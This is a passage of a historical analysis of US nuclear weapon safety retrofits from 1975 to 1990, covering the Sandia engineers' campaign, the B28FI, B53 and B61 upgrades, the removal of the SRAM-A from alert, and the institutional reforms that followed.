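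Persuasion got results when the listener could act on his own authority. In June 1980 Peurifoy, Charlie Burks and Spray briefed Major General Howard Leaf, the inspector general of the Air Force. Stevens could not recall that office being involved in nuclear weapons safety before. In December Peurifoy briefed a retired general, who told the Air Force chief of staff, and Leaf heard a second briefing in January 1981. Leaf's interest led to the improvements in firefighting and engine-starting procedures at bomber bases, but he did not modify any bombs.

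Inside Sandia, Spray was much more successful. He taught hundreds of people a year in a room set aside for the burned parts, and designers gradually changed how they worked. He thought it helped that he could not give orders. "I had no authority and did not want it," he recalled. Because his group was separate from the weapon projects, designers had less reason to suspect him of defending a rival design. They also knew him as a colleague. He explained what was wrong and what principle a solution had to satisfy, and left the engineering to them.

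This is probably largely true, but Spray did not rely on persuasion alone. He occasionally took a dispute to Howard, and designers of new weapons knew that Peurifoy might not sign their release. An adviser without authority can be friendly when someone with authority backs him. Spray had no such backing when he spoke to the Air Force about a B28.

When Stevens listed independence among the conditions for good safety work, Howard asked him to describe it as a method rather than an end in itself. Howard wanted it to bring in considerations that might be left out if the people responsible for fighting a war were the only judges. Stevens added a phrase in response. He thought technical competence mattered more than independence.

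### Who knew about the accidents

Secrecy made persuasion harder, and even the engineers had trouble learning about accidents. When Carlson reviewed past accidents in the late 1950s, he found little data and no proper channel for telling Sandia's designers about new ones. His work helped establish a joint centre for coordinating accident response, which opened next to the laboratory in February 1958. Sandia's contacts on the Air Force safety group usually passed on the news before the centre did.

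Designers could still spend years on a weapon without knowing what had happened to similar ones, as Peurifoy did until 1973. Schlosser writes that the United States often kept secrets from its own weapon designers more successfully than from the Soviet Union. After Thule, the two agencies agreed that the AEC should hear promptly of any accident and could send a team anywhere in the world. But Schlosser reports that in the mid-1970s, after Peurifoy began pressing for retrofits, he learned that the services had stopped telling him about accidents. The services disagreed with him and controlled the reports he needed to show that the danger was real.

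Study results were also withheld or delayed. From 1975 to 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran their own review of the safety and control of the stockpile. Bill Hoagland of Sandia worked on it full time at their invitation, yet neither Sandia nor the civilian agency received the results. The Army often took several years to publish its safety group's reports and its planned responses. A new version of the directive ended these delays in 1984 by setting a four-month limit.

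Some of the secrecy was justified, since a full account of how a bomb might go off by accident could help somebody set one off deliberately. But secrecy also meant that the public heard mostly reassurance. After the Damascus explosion in 1980, the Energy Department asked the laboratories for material that officials could use to explain nuclear weapon safety to the public. Sandia produced a set of slides and six supporting documents, including answers to 117 possible questions and a 243-page summary of the safety features of every weapon in the stockpile. Los Alamos and Livermore preferred something much shorter and more general. Stevens writes that hardly anyone used Sandia's package except for the long summary, which emergency response centres kept as a reference.

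## Which weapons were upgraded between 1975 and 1988?

By the end of 1988, the government had upgraded at least some of the alert bombs of three types in Fowler's table. Factories were rebuilding the B61-1 with full enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) and insensitive high explosive (IHE). The B28FI and the B53 had received a simpler modification that did not meet modern standards. Most other gains came from introducing new weapons built with ENDS and retiring old ones.

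Retrofit work did not begin until 1979. The government spent the first four years after the Fowler letter studying the problem and deciding what to fix first.

### The joint safety study

The joint study's charter of May 1975 allowed a year for the work. According to Stevens, it followed the arrangement that Walske had used for the Safeguard antimissile system in 1972. ERDA and each of the three services formed a technical working group. A steering group decided which weapons to review first, settled conflicts and made sure the groups used a common method.

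The charter referred to "modern safety standards", a term that had to be defined. Stan Spray and his Sandia colleague Jay Grear persuaded the groups to adopt one definition, a scale for rating how safely a weapon's parts would respond in an accident. They also devised an index that ranked possible accidents by severity and likelihood. Their example for a missile's re-entry vehicle, which carries the warhead back through the atmosphere, included an aircraft crash followed by fire, a collision with a fuel truck, lightning, and electrical power from a maintenance building.

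Ranking accidents let the groups set priorities without knowing how likely an old weapon was to detonate. Suppose two types of bomb have the same unknown chance *p* of detonating in a fire, but one type is in ten times as many fires. Its total risk is about ten times as great whether *p* is one in 100 or one in a million, so a planner can decide which type to fix first. But whether either type is worth fixing at all depends on *p*, so the method could not settle the argument over cost.

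Stevens thought the groups' technical work was remarkably good, partly because the services and laboratories had picked people for their competence rather than their experience on the older safety committees. He also described the response to the Fowler letter as mostly delay, under the pretext that each weapon needed detailed study.

Both judgements seem right. The services had taken part in the study, so they could not easily dismiss its findings as Sandia's opinion. The Energy Department later used those findings as the technical basis for its own plan. But Sandia could have designed a retrofit for the B28FI while the groups were working. Peurifoy had proposed one in February 1974, but development did not start until April 1979.

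The Joint Chiefs of Staff's separate review left accidental nuclear detonation to the joint study and, by Stevens's account, did nothing of consequence about plutonium dispersal.

### Brodie's timetable

Dick Brodie, who had moved to Sandia, turned the joint study's findings into a timetable. On 30 November 1977 Peurifoy sent a draft to the Energy Department, the other laboratories and Don Cotter at the Pentagon. Sandia National Laboratories later reprinted the schedule for fiscal years 1979 and 1980. (The US government's fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.)

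Brodie proposed hardware changes only where he thought they were needed. His proposals for the Genie rocket and the B53 required no new parts. For the Genie, he wanted new safety rules to stop crews loading live warheads in peacetime, and retired warheads without nuclear material for training. He wanted the B53 taken off normal peacetime alert.

Technicians were to fit electrical safety kits to the B28FI and the Titan II missile's warhead at their bases. They were also to convert the B61-2 to the B61-5, a new version with ENDS. Work on the Nike Hercules warhead was to follow in 1980, the same year a factory was to start rebuilding the B61-0 and B61-1 with IHE and better electrical protection. Brodie planned to finish the Titan II warheads in fiscal 1980. Less than two weeks before that fiscal year ended, the explosion at Damascus threw one of these warheads out of its silo.

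In his covering letter, Peurifoy was less insistent on retrofits than his reputation might suggest, and was willing to accept replacement of old weapons as long as it happened. He wrote that without further pressure to replace them, a substantial refurbishment would be necessary, but that the government could avoid spending resources on less capable weapons if it modernised its forces in a more innovative way.

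Brodie's plan treated the B28FI kit as a temporary measure until the B77 replaced the bomb between 1982 and 1985, but the government cancelled the B77 within about a month of the draft. The cancellation made the kit more important because the B28FI would have to stay in service longer.

### The Energy Department's version

The Energy Department's Albuquerque office developed Sandia's work into a formal proposal, and Major General Joseph Bratton's weapons division sent it to the Pentagon in September 1978. The planners ranked each weapon by its military shortcomings, its exposure and susceptibility to accidents or security threats, and how much a problem with it could affect national policy.

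One example was a warhead that stray electrical signals could affect once it was attached to its missile. The concern was greater if the missile stood on continuous alert than if the military kept the two apart in peacetime. It also depended on whether the missile was underground in a remote part of the United States or above ground near a large town in an allied country.

The department put the B28FI first, followed by the Genie, the W31 warhead of the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles, and the older B61s. This order roughly matches Brodie's later recollection of the weapons that had worried Sandia most. The W69, the warhead of the SRAM missile, was not among these first projects, so the department, like the Pentagon, gave it a lower priority.

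The planners assumed that factories would be busy with new weapons for most of the next eleven years, so they relied on kits that technicians could install at bases. They proposed modifying only as many weapons as necessary. For the B28FI, this meant only the bombs on alert, since a bomb in storage was much less likely to be in an aircraft fire.

Herman Roser, who ran the Albuquerque office, noted that nobody had yet requested or budgeted the money for the plan. Defense Department approval alone would therefore not be enough to start the work on time.

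### Wade's reply

James Wade, Cotter's successor, replied for the Defense Department on 20 March 1979. He strongly supported the goal of a safer and more secure stockpile, but his first priority was to put modern safety features into new weapons. The House Armed Services Committee panel later traced the slow pace of retrofits to this policy. The budget for improving old weapons was limited, and production of new ones came first.

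Wade attached two lists. The first ranked nine modifications by priority and gave the fiscal year in which each should start. He accepted the proposals for the B28FI and the B61s but changed the numbers. The B28FI work was to start in 1981 and the B61 work in 1983.

The other entries had more conditions. The Genie retrofit depended on cost, feasibility and whether the country still needed nuclear air defence. The B43 and B53 modifications, planned for 1983, also required studies of cost and feasibility. For the Titan II warhead, the Air Force first had to decide whether it could use the unique signal. The Army had its own design for the W31, so the two departments had to settle their differences before work could begin.

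Some of these conditions were sensible. Designing a kit for a rocket that the Air Force was about to retire would have been wasteful, and a strong link is useless if the missile cannot send the signal that opens it. But the joint study had been the main answer to the Fowler letter, and more than four years after the letter, the Defense Department was asking for further studies of several of the same weapons.

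Wade's second list had seventeen entries that he did not recommend for modernisation, but he was not refusing to fix a dangerous weapon in every case. The W76 and W78 missile warheads, for instance, were new and already had ENDS. Wade expected B61s to replace the tactical B57 on alert, which would reduce the B57's exposure to accidents.

Leaving out the W69 was harder to justify. It had entered service only seven years earlier, it had no ENDS, and bombers carried it on alert. Wade wanted to put off any change until the Air Force had reviewed whether a safety modification was feasible and studied a possible successor missile with the Energy Department. He did not rule out a retrofit, but he set no date for starting one. He also wanted both departments to reconsider the excluded weapons periodically. The successor missile never entered service.

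Wade also made his approval of the B61-1 conditional on funding for planned modifications to the B-52 and FB-111 bombers. He wanted the rebuilt bombs and the aircraft modifications to arrive together. This avoided paying for bomb features that the aircraft could not use, but it meant that the bomb programme would stop if the aircraft programme lost its funding.

### The B28FI retrofit

Sandia began developing the B28FI kit in April 1979, a few weeks after Wade's reply. Engineers planned to remove the bomb's arm/safe switch and replace its high-voltage thermal battery with a low-voltage power supply. A thermal battery produces power once heat melts the material inside it, so a fire might activate one. The engineers also planned to add a strong link that opened only for the unique signal.

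In April 1980 Morgan Sparks, Sandia's president, told the House Armed Services Committee that the budget left out the money requested for the stockpile improvement program, the wider effort to bring old weapons up to modern standards or retire them. He hoped the money would come in fiscal 1982. In September 1980, the fire at Grand Forks reached a bomber that probably carried four B28s.

George Dacey, Sparks's successor, reported to the Energy Department in the second half of 1981 that the design was complete after a one-year delay over production funding. By then the kit also included a new electronic lock and better resistance to electromagnetic radiation. Engineers had started to worry about the reliability of the capacitors in the old firing sets, so the factory would screen those as they came back. The first kits were due to reach the Air Force in April 1983.

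A presidential task group under Judge William Clark gave a later start date of 1984. In its 1985 findings, the group called it "distressing" that the government had identified the technical means in 1973 but had not begun modifying weapons until 1984. This date does not necessarily conflict with Dacey's, because he was forecasting the first delivery of kits, while the group was describing when work on the weapons began. If the kits arrived on time, technicians may have needed several months before they could start fitting them, though a further delay is also possible.

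Work apparently stopped in 1985 and later resumed. *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy's joint report to the president for 1988, records that all B28s on alert now had the modification. The work had taken more than fourteen years from Peurifoy's first proposal and more than nine from the start of development.

The two departments added that the modified bombs still did not meet modern safety criteria, probably because they had only one strong link instead of two. If the new switch failed no more than once in 1,000 accidents, as a strong link should, and the chance of detonation had previously been one in 100 per accident, the retrofit removed about

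(0.01 − 0.001) / 0.01 = 90 per cent

of the risk. The remaining risk would still have been about 1,000 times the Walske limit. Even so, a partial retrofit in 1976 would probably have prevented more risk than a perfect one in 1988.

The Air Force had also stopped using unmodified B28s on alert and in exercises that practised loading bombers for war. The departments told the president that this had made the B28 significantly safer. The restriction needed no kit, and it resembled the limits on alert that Stevens says Sandia recommended in 1974.

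The next edition of the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy's *Nuclear Weapons Surety*, which covers 1989, lists the B28FI among the weapons whose retirement was complete. If that includes the modified bombs, some of them may have had their new safety switches for only a year or two.

### The B53 and the B61-1

The B53 retrofit was much faster. The Air Force had placed this bomb in inactive reserve in 1984, but in 1987 it wanted the bomb back on B-52s. That February, the Energy Department began an accelerated programme to design a kit with a single strong link, and technicians had fitted the last one by October 1988. Development and installation took twenty months in total, whereas Sandia had expected to need four years just to deliver the first kits for the B28FI.

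Engineers did not need a decade to make an old bomb safer. The comparison is not entirely fair, because there were probably fewer B53s to modify and Sandia could use what it had learned from the B28. Wade's list had left the B53 pending a study of cost and feasibility since 1979. This time the Air Force wanted the bomb on alert, and the Energy Department funded the work and treated it as urgent.

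The factory rebuilt B61-1 bombs as B61-7s, with ENDS and IHE. Wade had wanted the rebuilding to start in fiscal 1983. In July 1985 a review group found that the new design met its military requirements with two minor exceptions, and the Defense Department accepted it that November. By the end of 1988 B61-7s had replaced every B61-1 on alert, and a year later the last B61-1s had left the stockpile for conversion.

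Stevens writes that the government undertook only three hardware retrofits, presumably on these three bombs. He adds that early retirements and changes in deployment achieved the aims of six other projects. Counting only the retrofits would therefore understate what the stockpile improvement program achieved, because a retired bomb cannot detonate in a fire and a bomb in storage is less likely to be in one. However, retirement did not make the weapons any safer in the years before it happened.

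The W31 was one of the projects that fell behind. Resolving the Army's objections to the Energy Department's design took until late 1980, and by then Sandia's engineers were busy with other weapons. In 1981 Dacey still could not say when the design would be finished. The military retired the Nike Hercules version because the missile was obsolete, and finished removing it from the stockpile in 1989.

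### New weapons with ENDS

Peurifoy had more success with new designs, since he could refuse to release them without the safety devices. He dates the first weapon with ENDS to 1976. The House Armed Services Committee panel and Sandia National Laboratories both give 1977, and Sandia identifies the weapon as the B61-5. The later date better fits Stevens's recollection that the bomb reached production in late 1977. Peurifoy may have been counting from an earlier stage of the work.

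By the end of the 1980s, the stockpile also included new versions of the B61, the high-yield B83 bomb, cruise missile warheads, and warheads for the Trident, Minuteman III and MX missiles, all with ENDS. The B83 was by then one of the weapons due to replace the B53 and the B28, which Fowler had expected the B77 to replace.

Wade's preference for new weapons therefore improved safety. Its main weakness was that it did not reduce the greatest risks first. A new warhead for a missile in a silo might be much safer than its predecessor, but it did not make an old bomb on an aircraft beside a runway any safer. Doing that would have required the government to put more effort into the weapons that crews kept loaded on bombers.

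Production capacity limited the pace of safety upgrades. In their report for 1989, the Departments of Energy and Defense said that this pace depended on the Energy Department's funding and factories, not on the Defense Department's purchases of missiles and aircraft. But the services' orders for warheads took up much of the factories' capacity, and from 1979 the stated policy favoured new warheads over safety kits when the two competed for production.

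### What happened to the weapons in Fowler's table

The table below compares Wade's position with what had happened by the end of 1989. Starting dates are fiscal years.

| Weapon | Defense Department's position in March 1979 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| W25 (Genie) | Retrofit from 1981 if feasible and still needed | Retired in the mid-1980s |
| W28 (Hound Dog) | On neither list | Retired, apparently by 1979 |
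| B28 EX and RE | On neither list | No known retrofit; any still in service in 1988 were due to retire by the early 1990s |
| B28FI | Retrofit from 1981 | Partial retrofit of alert bombs between about 1984 and 1988; retirement complete in 1989 |
| B43 | Retrofit one version from 1983 if feasible | No known retrofit; still without ENDS in Kidder's 1991 assessment |
| B53 | Retrofit from 1983 if feasible | Partial retrofit of alert bombs completed in October 1988 |
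| B57, both versions | No retrofit for now | No known retrofit; replacement for the Navy's bombs in development |
| B61-0 and B61-2 | Rebuild from 1983 | Not yet rebuilt; new versions in development |
| B61-1 | Rebuild from 1983 | B61-7 design accepted in 1985; all B61-1s withdrawn for conversion by the end of 1989 |
| W69 (SRAM) | No retrofit until further studies | No retrofit; replacement in development |
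| W72 (Walleye) | On neither list | Retired, apparently by 1979 |

Fowler had proposed his programme for the decade after 1974. Five years after that decade ended, the B57-2, B61-0, B61-2 and W69 could still behave unpredictably in some accidents, and the Air Force might load any of them in an exercise. The two departments acknowledged in their report for 1989 that progress had been slower than they had planned or wanted.

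According to a House Armed Services Committee panel, about 52 per cent of all US nuclear weapons had enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) at the beginning of 1990, and 25 per cent had insensitive high explosive. The share with ENDS had risen by an average of about four percentage points a year since the first ENDS weapon entered service in 1977. At that rate, the last weapon without ENDS would have left the stockpile in about 2002, thirty years after Sandia had the design ready.

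The 52 per cent figure counts every weapon equally, so it does not measure how much of the risk the government had removed. If ten weapons in a stockpile of 100 stood on alert aircraft and accounted for 90 per cent of the accident risk, putting ENDS in 52 of the others would leave more than 90 per cent of the original risk. Putting ENDS in only the ten on alert would remove nearly all of that 90 per cent, but the official figure would be 10 per cent.

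The real stockpile was safer than that, because the alert B28s and B53s now had some protection and the B61-7 had much more. By the end of 1988, the W69 was the only weapon on bomber alert whose protection against accidental nuclear detonation had not been improved.

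## Why did the SRAM-A missiles come off alert in 1990?

At the end of 1988, Strategic Air Command still had SRAM-A missiles, about a thousand according to Schlosser, loaded on bombers that were ready to take off. In June 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered them off alert. The missile's safety had not changed, and the official plan had been to keep it on alert until about 1998. In the eighteen months before Cheney's order, the argument about the missile's safety had reached two cabinet secretaries, then Congress and the newspapers.

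### Moe's review

On 26 February 1988 Peurifoy, by now a Sandia vice president, wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programme. (This was not the James Wade who had answered for the Pentagon in 1979.) Peurifoy wanted the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior joint body that had replaced the MLC, to visit Sandia and hear about the older weapons. Stevens says Peurifoy got no reply.

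In March Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the subject with Joseph Salgado, the under secretary of energy. Salgado agreed that it was serious, said that both secretaries should already have heard about it, and named Troy Wade as the person to act. Wade then exchanged letters with Robert Barker, who held Don Cotter's old job as the Pentagon's assistant for atomic energy. Stevens, who does not give Wade's or Barker's side, calls the exchange evasive. He says that the two men had worked together on Livermore's nuclear tests, and he believes that they kept the issue from their superiors.

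The review that eventually took up the missile began with Ted Dobry, a safety official at the Energy Department who wanted the department to adopt the probabilistic methods of the civilian nuclear industry. By Stevens's account, Dobry hoped that a management review would support him, and the report on the Challenger space shuttle accident gave him a good excuse to ask for one. The department hired a contractor, Pacific-Sierra Research, and Gordon Moe, one of the company's senior officers, led the work. Moe, the former Sandia engineer, had advised the Nixon and Ford White Houses on weapons policy. He later said that Peurifoy and his ally in the department, John Meinhardt, chose him because no agency or general could sideline him.

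Peurifoy was the panel's technical adviser. During its work, the SRAM-A became the panel's main example of how the government mishandled safety problems. In its July 1988 report, the panel proposed stronger leadership from the Energy Department and warned that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until the issues it had raised were resolved. Moe briefed officials around the government on the findings. He recalled that the military audiences were unpleasant, the Pentagon's civilians were not much happier, and the briefings led to little action.

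### Two letters and a board of lawyers

In March 1989 Peurifoy arranged for Sandia's lawyers to examine whether the laboratory had done enough to warn the government. Jim Ney, who ran its nuclear safety department, presented the history of three weapons that a B-52 could carry: the B28FI bomb, the W69 warhead of the SRAM-A, and the W80 cruise missile warhead, which had modern safety features. Stevens, who was not involved, concludes from the documents that the review found Sandia had met its formal obligations and had sometimes gone outside normal channels as well. The review did nothing to prevent an accident, though its finding would have been useful to Sandia after one.

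One of Welber's last acts as president was to sign a letter about the government's failure to deal with the remaining safety problems. His staff had drafted it for the under secretary of energy, but Welber softened the wording and addressed it to Troy Wade instead, because he wanted to keep good relations with the office directly above Sandia. Wade did not answer it, and he had not answered Peurifoy's letter a year earlier.

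### Senator Glenn's visit

On 26 April 1989 Senators John Glenn of Ohio and Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico spent half a day at Sandia. Peurifoy had thirty minutes to talk about safety. He showed them a picture of the Grand Forks fire, a display of the roughly 800 officials who had already heard the case, and Moe's study. Glenn asked what James Watkins, a retired admiral who had recently become secretary of energy, thought of it. Peurifoy replied that Watkins did not know about it. Glenn was about to travel with Watkins and promised to bring it up.

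The Energy Department then rehired Moe to brief the secretary. Moe insisted that Peurifoy come too, but Peurifoy was on holiday in Texas, and his boss refused to approve the travel money. Al Narath, who had opposed the retrofit in 1974 and had just succeeded Welber as president, wanted Peurifoy at a management meeting on the day of the briefing. After some discussion, Narath let him attend the briefing instead.

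Watkins's staff reviewed the briefing beforehand and told Moe he could not say such things, but he said them anyway. As Moe remembers it, Watkins was appalled, said an accident would be very embarrassing to the president, and promised to speak to Cheney the next day.

According to the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy, both secretaries received a briefing on 13 July 1989. The briefing led to a new safety committee under the Nuclear Weapons Council. The committee commissioned a study of the SRAM-A that autumn, but the missiles stayed on the bombers.

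### What officials told the president

Meanwhile the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy were arguing over what to write about the missile. A presidential directive, the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Safety, Security, and Control* (1988), required them to send the president a joint report on weapon safety by 30 June each year. The energy secretary signed the first report after the directive, *Nuclear Weapons Surety Report 1987* (1988), on 15 July, about two weeks late, but the directive had been issued only three days before the deadline.

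The next report took much longer. Stevens writes that Sandia's staff met "a wall of resistance" from junior officers working for Barker and for Troy Wade when they tried to include the SRAM-A. Officials at both departments later told R. Jeffrey Smith of The Washington Post that the Pentagon's objections had delayed the report by more than three months. The printed copy is dated 21 September 1989, twelve weeks after the deadline, which fits Smith's account if the report took a little longer to reach the White House.

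Despite the resistance, the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy singled out the SRAM-A among the weapons on bomber alert in the final text of the report. They told the president that its safety was of "great interest and concern" to both of them. They also wrote that they had no significant disagreements about safety, which was strange because they had spent the summer arguing over the report, unless they meant only that they had settled on a text.

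According to the same report, a successor missile, the SRAM II, would begin to replace the SRAM-A in 1993 and finish in 1998. Officials had moved the last deliveries up from 1999. Until replacement was nearly complete, the old missile would stay on alert and take part in loading exercises. If the SRAM II ran late, engineers could put its safer warhead, the W89, into the old missile, but on a later schedule.

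These dates contradict the Air Force's argument that its last unmodified weapons would be gone within months. The government's plan gave a timeline of up to nine years for the SRAM-A.

The U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy wrote in their report for 1989 that the replacement would be finished in 1998 at the earliest, which had previously been the planned date. Problems with the new missile and cuts to the funding for fitting it to the B-1B bomber had already delayed the W89 by a year. The departments wrote that removing the SRAM-A was "desired", but that they had nothing to replace it with. They also said that restrictions the Air Force had introduced reduced the risk significantly.

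The Energy Department had also changed its mind on a more basic question, whether special procedures could make up for the weaker design of older weapons. In the report for 1988, the two departments had said that they did, and that all of these weapons therefore met the Pentagon's safety standards. A year later the Energy Department said it could no longer verify this for certain weapons, because procedures could not fully compensate for missing safety features. Sandia had been saying much the same since 1974.

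A catalogue dates what seems to be this report by the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy to 22 June 1990. If that is right, the president received its defence of keeping the missiles on alert about two weeks after Cheney took them off. The report covered 1989, so perhaps nobody thought to update it.

### Cheney's two orders

In May 1990 Watkins and the directors of the three weapons laboratories testified at hearings of the House and Senate armed services committees. When members asked about the SRAM-A, all three directors expressed concern, and Stevens thought Livermore's director did so most strongly. Peurifoy was less impressed and recalled that "much dodging took place".

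Smith then published a series of articles. On 23 May he described the quarrel over the annual report. Watkins told Smith he had used it to get the Pentagon to accept the new safety committee, and would have gone to President Bush on his own if he had not been satisfied that people were discussing the matter properly. On 25 May Smith reported that the Defense Department had decided to leave the SRAM-A on alert, and described the directors' testimony.

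Cheney reversed that decision within about two weeks. In early June he ordered the missiles off the alert bombers until the safety study was finished. At about the same time, the House Armed Services Committee appointed Sidney Drell's panel.

Barker had written the study's terms, and he required numerical estimates of the risk, which the Energy Department had long considered impossible to produce for the old hardware. The department's member of the joint safety group had already concluded, without numbers, that the missile did not meet the standards, but this was a minority opinion. The demand for numbers could easily have prevented an answer, but in July 1990 the analysts, many of them specialists from Sandia, reported that the missile's safety was inadequate. Stevens does not give their figures.

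In December Cheney made the ban permanent. Stevens dates the decision to 9 December, but The New York Times carried the news that day, so Cheney probably made it a day or two earlier. The order stopped crews from loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime but left it in the stockpile.

### Why then?

Each of the usual explanations for the decision has some merit, but the circumstances they cite had existed for very different lengths of time when Cheney acted.

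| Explanation | In place by | Time until Cheney's first order |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence at Sandia | November 1974, the Fowler letter | 15½ years |
| Few old weapons left on alert | October 1988, the last B53 retrofit | 20 months |
| An ally with access to the top | July 1989, the briefing of both secretaries | 11 months |
| Easing of the Cold War | November 1989, the opening of the Berlin Wall | 7 months |
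| Publicity | May 1990, the hearings and articles | About 2 weeks |

On timing alone, publicity and pressure from Congress explain the June order best. The study's findings had not yet been reported, and Smith's article of 25 May shows that the Pentagon had considered removing the missiles and decided against it. It is hard to see what else could have changed Cheney's mind in two weeks. But Smith could write those articles only because two departments were in dispute, and they were in dispute because Watkins had taken the engineers' side. Stevens also credits "a leak to the media", but does not say who leaked.

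Stevens thinks it "nonsensical" to say that the laboratory directors brought about the decision. Narath reportedly complained afterwards that he had been "blindsided". Stevens is right that the directors did not start the campaign, but he probably gives them too little credit for its outcome. Their testimony was part of what Smith reported, and a Pentagon official could not easily dismiss a concern that the heads of all three laboratories had just expressed to Congress.

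Watkins's support mattered because he was in the cabinet and could speak to Cheney and the president as an equal, or nearly so. Salgado, a rank lower, had agreed with Sandia in March 1988 but then passed the matter back down to Troy Wade. Even Watkins's support was not enough, though. Cheney had known about the problem for almost eleven months when he acted, and in that time Watkins had obtained only a committee, a study and a few paragraphs in a report.

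Peurifoy was as persistent in 1979 as in 1989, so his persistence cannot explain the timing. It does explain why Glenn heard a complete case, supported by Moe's study, in a half-day visit. Stan Spray and Moe both thought that nothing would have happened without Peurifoy. Moe found the briefings frightening but thought they did not focus enough on how serious the danger was. He also noticed that Dick Brodie, a former fighter pilot, could tell a Pentagon audience the same things Moe had and get a much friendlier response. Peurifoy was not known for tact, so the engineers may have chosen the wrong person for some of those meetings.

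Taking the SRAM-A off alert was a small request because few old weapons remained. In 1974 Sandia had questioned the safety of every bomb and missile that US aircraft carried. By the end of 1988 the B28s and B53s on alert had their partial retrofits, and bombers could also carry the B61-7, the B83 and new cruise missiles, so they would still have weapons without the SRAM-A. Removing it required only an order, with no new hardware or retrofit budget, and the Air Force had set a precedent when it stopped using unmodified B28s on alert. But all this was already true twenty months before Cheney acted, when the departments were still planning to wait for the SRAM II, so it made the decision easier without giving anyone a reason to make it.

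The easing of the Cold War also does not explain the missiles' removal on its own. A commander who thought a Soviet attack unlikely could give up some alert missiles more comfortably, but the Pentagon chose to keep the SRAM-A on alert in May 1990, half a year after the Berlin Wall opened.

On 27 September 1991 President Bush took all US strategic bombers off alert and cancelled the SRAM II. If Cheney had done nothing, the old missiles would have come off the bombers then, about fifteen months later than they did. The cancellation also shows how bad the official plan was, since the plan was to keep an unsafe missile in service until the SRAM II replaced it, and the SRAM II was never deployed.

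So how much did the final campaign achieve? Suppose that the missiles on alert carried a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accidental nuclear explosion, which is a pessimistic figure. Compared with the official date of 1998, removing them in 1990 avoided about eight years of exposure, or a total chance of

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8 per cent.

Compared with waiting for Bush's 1991 decision, the 1990 order avoided fifteen months on alert, or a risk of about 0.12 per cent. This second comparison is closer to what would have happened without the order, but nobody in the spring of 1990 could have counted on Bush's decision. Avoiding even a 0.12 per cent risk would have been worth a great deal, given how little the order required.

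### Could the engineers have won sooner?

Moe thought that Fowler and Peurifoy had gone to the wrong person in 1974. He would have tried Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or its staff instead of General Graves. Moe worked on weapons in the White House in the early 1970s and did not recall anyone from Sandia raising the matter with him. When he heard in the late 1980s that nobody could predict what the old weapons would do in an accident, he asked Peurifoy if it was true. He believed he would have passed it upward if he had heard it while on the National Security Council staff.

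James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense in November 1974, was an obvious person to tell about the risk because he had previously chaired the AEC. Stevens says that the Fowler letter recommended telling the secretary, but there is no sign that anyone did. In 1985, when he was out of office and could only make recommendations, Schlesinger was vice chairman of Judge Clark's task group, which criticised the delay. Peurifoy served on the group's secretariat.

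Peurifoy's list of senior officials briefed at Sandia supports the same conclusion. The first elected officials on it are two members of the House Armed Services Committee who came in January 1988. The list leaves out briefings given elsewhere, and Sandia's president had testified to Congress about the upgrade programme in 1980. Still, the engineers spent thirteen years briefing mainly officers and appointees, and their breakthrough came about fifteen months after members of Congress began attending.

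The biologist Matthew Meselson took a more direct route when he campaigned against American biological weapons in the 1960s. He recalled deciding at the outset that only the president could stop the programme. He knew Henry Kissinger from Harvard and wrote papers for him, expecting them to reach President Nixon, who renounced the weapons in 1969. But Meselson was an eminent scientist outside the government, and by his own account the military had never much liked biological weapons, whereas Strategic Air Command very much wanted its bombs and missiles on alert. Peurifoy had no such connections, and Moe, who worked under Kissinger for a time, doubted that Peurifoy would have thought to ask for an introduction.

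Earlier access would probably have helped, but less than Moe's account suggests. The engineers needed eleven months and a newspaper campaign even with Watkins on their side, few old weapons left and the Cold War ending. In 1974 a sympathetic secretary would have faced the same objections about many more weapons. He might well have restricted the worst of them on alert, or started the B28 kits years before 1979, but he seems less likely to have pushed through all of Fowler's list.

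Peurifoy could also have resigned and spoken out. Moe doubted that this would have changed anything, though he did not rule it out. Peurifoy would have lost his security clearances and, with them, access to current evidence, which would have made it much easier for the Air Force to contradict him. He would also have lost his authority to sign off on new weapons, which had done more for safety than any of the briefings.

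Staying inside also had drawbacks. A note in Peurifoy's papers records that he received a poor performance rating in 1989, the year he briefed Glenn. Moe, too, had less freedom than he had thought. Stevens writes that Pacific-Sierra did much of its business with the military and that Moe's zeal apparently caused displeasure there. Moe left the firm, went back to university, and later returned as an ordinary staff member.

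Peurifoy retired in April 1991, four months after Cheney made the ban permanent. He told Schlosser many times that he regretted not having been braver. He had objected to much of what the system did, including its use of secrecy to hide mistakes, but he had followed its rules. Moe's argument is a good answer to the idea that Peurifoy should have resigned in the 1970s, but a weaker answer to his regret, because he could have been braver without resigning. He could have gone to Congress through classified channels long before 1988 and kept his clearance.

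## How was the safety process reformed after 1985?

Between 1985 and 1990, three official reviews examined why known safety problems had gone unresolved for so long. The reviewers mostly blamed the committees and reporting lines between the engineers and the two cabinet secretaries. Congress and the two departments adopted much of what the reviewers proposed, though often years later or in a weaker form.

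### The Clark and Moe reviews

The earliest of these reviews grew out of a dispute over which department should pay for warheads. In 1984, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, most members of the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted the Pentagon to take over paying for them from the Energy Department. That would have given the services a reason to care what a new warhead cost, but also given the Pentagon more control over the Energy Department, which was supposed to check its judgement on safety. Congress had President Reagan appoint a task group under Judge William Clark to study the question.

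Clark's group reported in 1985 that the relationship between the departments was "sound", but that they lacked good ways to oversee safety and settle disputes. It also called the long delay in modifying old weapons "distressing". The group proposed a Nuclear Weapons Council to make sure both departments did their duty, and a presidential directive confirming that both were responsible. It also suggested a separate administration for nuclear weapons inside the Energy Department, with its own budget and a head who reported directly to the secretary.

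Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council in November 1986. Its three members were the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, who chaired it, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and one official from the Energy Department. The law required them to "consider" safety issues but not to resolve them. Reagan issued a directive on shared responsibility in 1988. Congress did not set up a separate administration until 1999, when it created the National Nuclear Security Administration, largely because of a spying scandal at the laboratories.

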